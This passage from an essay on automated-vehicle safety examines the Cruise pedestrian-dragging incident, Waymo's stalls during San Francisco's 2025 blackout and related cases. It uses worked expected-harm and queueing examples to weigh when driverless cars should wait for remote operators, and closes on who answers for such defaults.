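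Many driverless taxis rely instead on remote staff, who have to connect to the car and work out what is happening from its cameras. Two cases from San Francisco show how this can fail. In one, a car acted without waiting for staff, and in the other, hundreds of cars were left waiting for them.

### A pedestrian under the car

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Koopman reconstructed the events from two reports that Cruise had commissioned.

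| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian in the next lane |
| −0.78 | She enters the taxi's lane about 6.6 metres ahead; braking now would avoid her |
| −0.25 | The taxi's software sends braking and steering commands |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 miles per hour; the software classifies this as a side impact |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 | It begins to pull over with her underneath |
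| Within 5 | Remote staff connect and find the taxi already moving |
| 5.8 | The software detects wheel slip and begins to slow the taxi |
| 8.8 | The taxi stops for good, after dragging her about 6 metres |

The taxi stopped for a twentieth of a second, then set off again to try to reach a minimal risk condition. After a collision, the software chose whether to pull over or stay put based on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed (Cruise, *Equipment Recall Report*, 2023). Pulling over is often sensible after two cars scrape each other, but the software chose it here because it had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact.

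Other faults contributed. The pedestrian was partly hidden from the lidar just before the impact. The software had lost track of her, although a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. A mapping error also helped set the taxi moving. Koopman suspects that Cruise's engineers may have favoured quick movement because the company had faced heavy criticism when its taxis stopped and blocked traffic. If so, they were trying to fix a default that made the taxis stop too readily.

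Cruise recalled 950 systems and changed the software so that, in the same situation, the car would stay where it was. It estimated that without the change, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Koopman proposes a broader rule that after a collision, a car should not move until its software has located every vulnerable person nearby, including anyone who might be underneath. The car should also wait briefly for remote staff. He cautions that the reports he used probably present Cruise as favourably as possible.

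The case for waiting is that a car can still pull over after 10 seconds, but it cannot undo dragging somebody. Suppose that the chance that someone is under the car after an impact like this is *p*, and that dragging a person counts as 100 units of harm. Moving at once then has an expected harm of 100*p*. Waiting adds 0.1 for the risk that another driver hits the stationary car, but it lets remote staff spot nine trapped people in ten, so its expected harm is 0.1 + 10*p*. Waiting is better whenever *p* is above about 1 in 900. On a fast motorway, the risk from following traffic might be fifty times as high, and waiting would be better only if *p* were above about 1 in 18.

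Waiting for a person only helps if someone responds. Cruise's remote staff connected within 5 seconds and could see and hear what had happened, so a short pause would probably have been enough that night.

### A city without traffic lights

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out. Waymo, a driverless-taxi company, had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes they first send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to cross, and wait for the reply.

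Waymo (2026) described the sequence in a filing to the state regulator. Its cars first detected dark traffic signals at about noon and had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose far above their usual number and replies slowed. Some cars stood still at junctions while they waited for replies. Waymo suspended its taxi service at about 5:55 pm.

The filing lists 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. One car could stop several times, but some public accounts reported the figure as more than 1,500 stalled cars. Waymo adds that the count includes stops in ordinary congestion, not only those at dark signals. The car drove on by itself after more than 96 per cent of the stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest.

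The delays still did harm. According to the county's transport authority, SFCTA, Waymo cars held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one at the substation. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for emergency services. The company had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide.

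A modest rise in demand can make the waits in a queue like this much longer. Suppose 20 operators serve one city and each request takes 30 seconds, so they can answer 40 a minute. If 36 requests arrive each minute, most cars wait only seconds. If 50 arrive, the backlog grows by 10 a minute, and after 20 minutes 200 cars are waiting and the newest will wait 5 minutes. On a normal day, cars need help for mostly unrelated reasons, so their requests are spread out. During the blackout, hundreds of cars needed help for the same reason at the same time.

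The stalled cars also got in each other's way. According to a commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, staff may have to free particular cars first to clear such a jam, which is difficult if the system treats every car as independent.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the confirmation checks to caution during the company's early deployment. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so the driving software could usually handle them. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests, and staff can now mark an area as blacked out so that cars there ask for help less often. Koopman blamed the company's management more than its software. Fortune (2025) reports that he thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as cars began having trouble, and that he asked what would happen in an earthquake.

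Dropping the check is also risky, because a car that crosses without approval may have misjudged the junction. But a remote operator can be wrong too. Libero's *I robotaxi Waymo si bloccano, intervengono le forze dell'ordine*, which summarises an investigation by the news site TechCrunch, describes an operator who mistakenly cleared a Waymo in Austin, Texas, to pass a school bus that was picking up children.

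### Where is it safe to stop?

In May 2026, a Waymo robotaxi carrying a passenger was caught in a flash flood in Atlanta. According to AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026), the car tried to pull over for safety, drove into a flooded church car park and got stuck, and a remote agent had to reverse it out. Pulling over is a standard default, but in this case it put the car in danger.

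Clark (2026) describes in *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* how some Waymo cars sat in San Francisco's holiday traffic until their batteries ran out. Because they had waited, the cars could no longer do anything else. During a fire near Redwood City, California, police told drivers to turn around and leave a highway against the normal direction of traffic. According to Libero, a Waymo could not do this, and the company had to call 911 and ask officers to drive it away.

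A car could do better by repeatedly choosing its next stopping place as it drives. If there is a suitable place every 100 metres, a car at 50 kilometres per hour needs a new one about every 7 seconds, and it can check each one in advance. This default works like the stored first answer of an anytime algorithm, and it can become outdated in the same way. In Atlanta, the water rose before the weather service had issued a flood warning.

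A default action only helps if the system detects that it should use it. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred driverless Waymos from the state's freeways because they kept entering active construction zones. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the latest incidents came after an earlier restriction and after Waymo had made corrections for similar ones in May. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes a recall the company issued later that month over closed freeway lanes and junctions where people were directing traffic by hand. The cars apparently failed to detect that the normal rules no longer applied, which a timer would not have fixed, and the public accounts do not suggest that they ran short of time.

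### Who bears the risk of delay?

A car that waits at a dark junction protects its passenger from a crash and its owner from blame for one. The delay mostly harms people outside the car, possibly including a patient several streets away whom the car's sensors cannot detect. Iserson allows a delay only if it does not add to the patient's risk. A vehicle's designers would have to extend that condition to everyone the vehicle might hold up.

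Suppose that crossing a dark junction without confirmation injures someone once in 100,000 crossings. Suppose also that a stall of several minutes seriously delays a patient's treatment once in 5,000 stalls, and that a wait of a few seconds does so once in 5 million waits. The table gives the expected number of people harmed if 1,000 cars face the choice.

| Default | Ordinary day, replies within seconds | Blackout, replies take minutes |
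|---|---|---|
| Cross without confirmation | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Wait for confirmation | 0.0002 | 0.2 |

With these invented figures, and if the confirmations are always right, waiting is fifty times safer on an ordinary day but twenty times more harmful in a blackout. An engineer who tested one car at a time would pick the wrong default for the blackout, because the harm comes from the number of cars waiting. A default with a time limit would do better. For instance, the car could wait 20 seconds and then cross as it would at a four-way stop.

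Adding up the harms like this treats them as equivalent, but some people think it is worse for a car to injure someone than to delay someone's treatment. They would want the car to wait longer, though probably not for 40 minutes in front of an ambulance.

### Who answers for the default?

When a default does harm, the decision people can question is one that engineers made months earlier, not one that anyone in the vehicle made. Cruise's engineers had decided that a car should pull over after a side impact, and Waymo's had decided that an uncertain car should wait.

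Under Wernaart's test of who should settle a moral question, lawmakers should decide where a fleet of taxis stops in an emergency. California has begun to act on part of this with a state law that gave companies until July 1, 2026 to staff a telephone line on which emergency services can reach a person within 30 seconds. The requirement does not limit how long a car waits for an operator. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes the engineer Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, who wants federal rules for remote operations, including backups for a catastrophic failure. In July 2026 a member of Congress proposed a bill on company hotlines and training for emergency services, according to KQED's *'Waymo' Coordination Needed* (2026).

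Regulators also need companies to disclose what their cars did. California said it suspended Cruise's driverless permits partly because the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the collision. SFCTA reports that at a San Francisco hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives apologised for the blackout but declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic. City officials objected that moving those cars was not the city's job. Without knowing how long each obstruction lasted, nobody outside the company can judge whether waiting was a reasonable default.

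When the default is to ask a person, blame can fall on someone who had little control. After the Tempe collision, prosecutors charged the operator and not Uber. An operator with 30 seconds and a video feed may likewise be held responsible for a choice that the designers handed over because their software could not make it. If designers rely on such a person, they should at least measure how often people in that position decide correctly in the time available.
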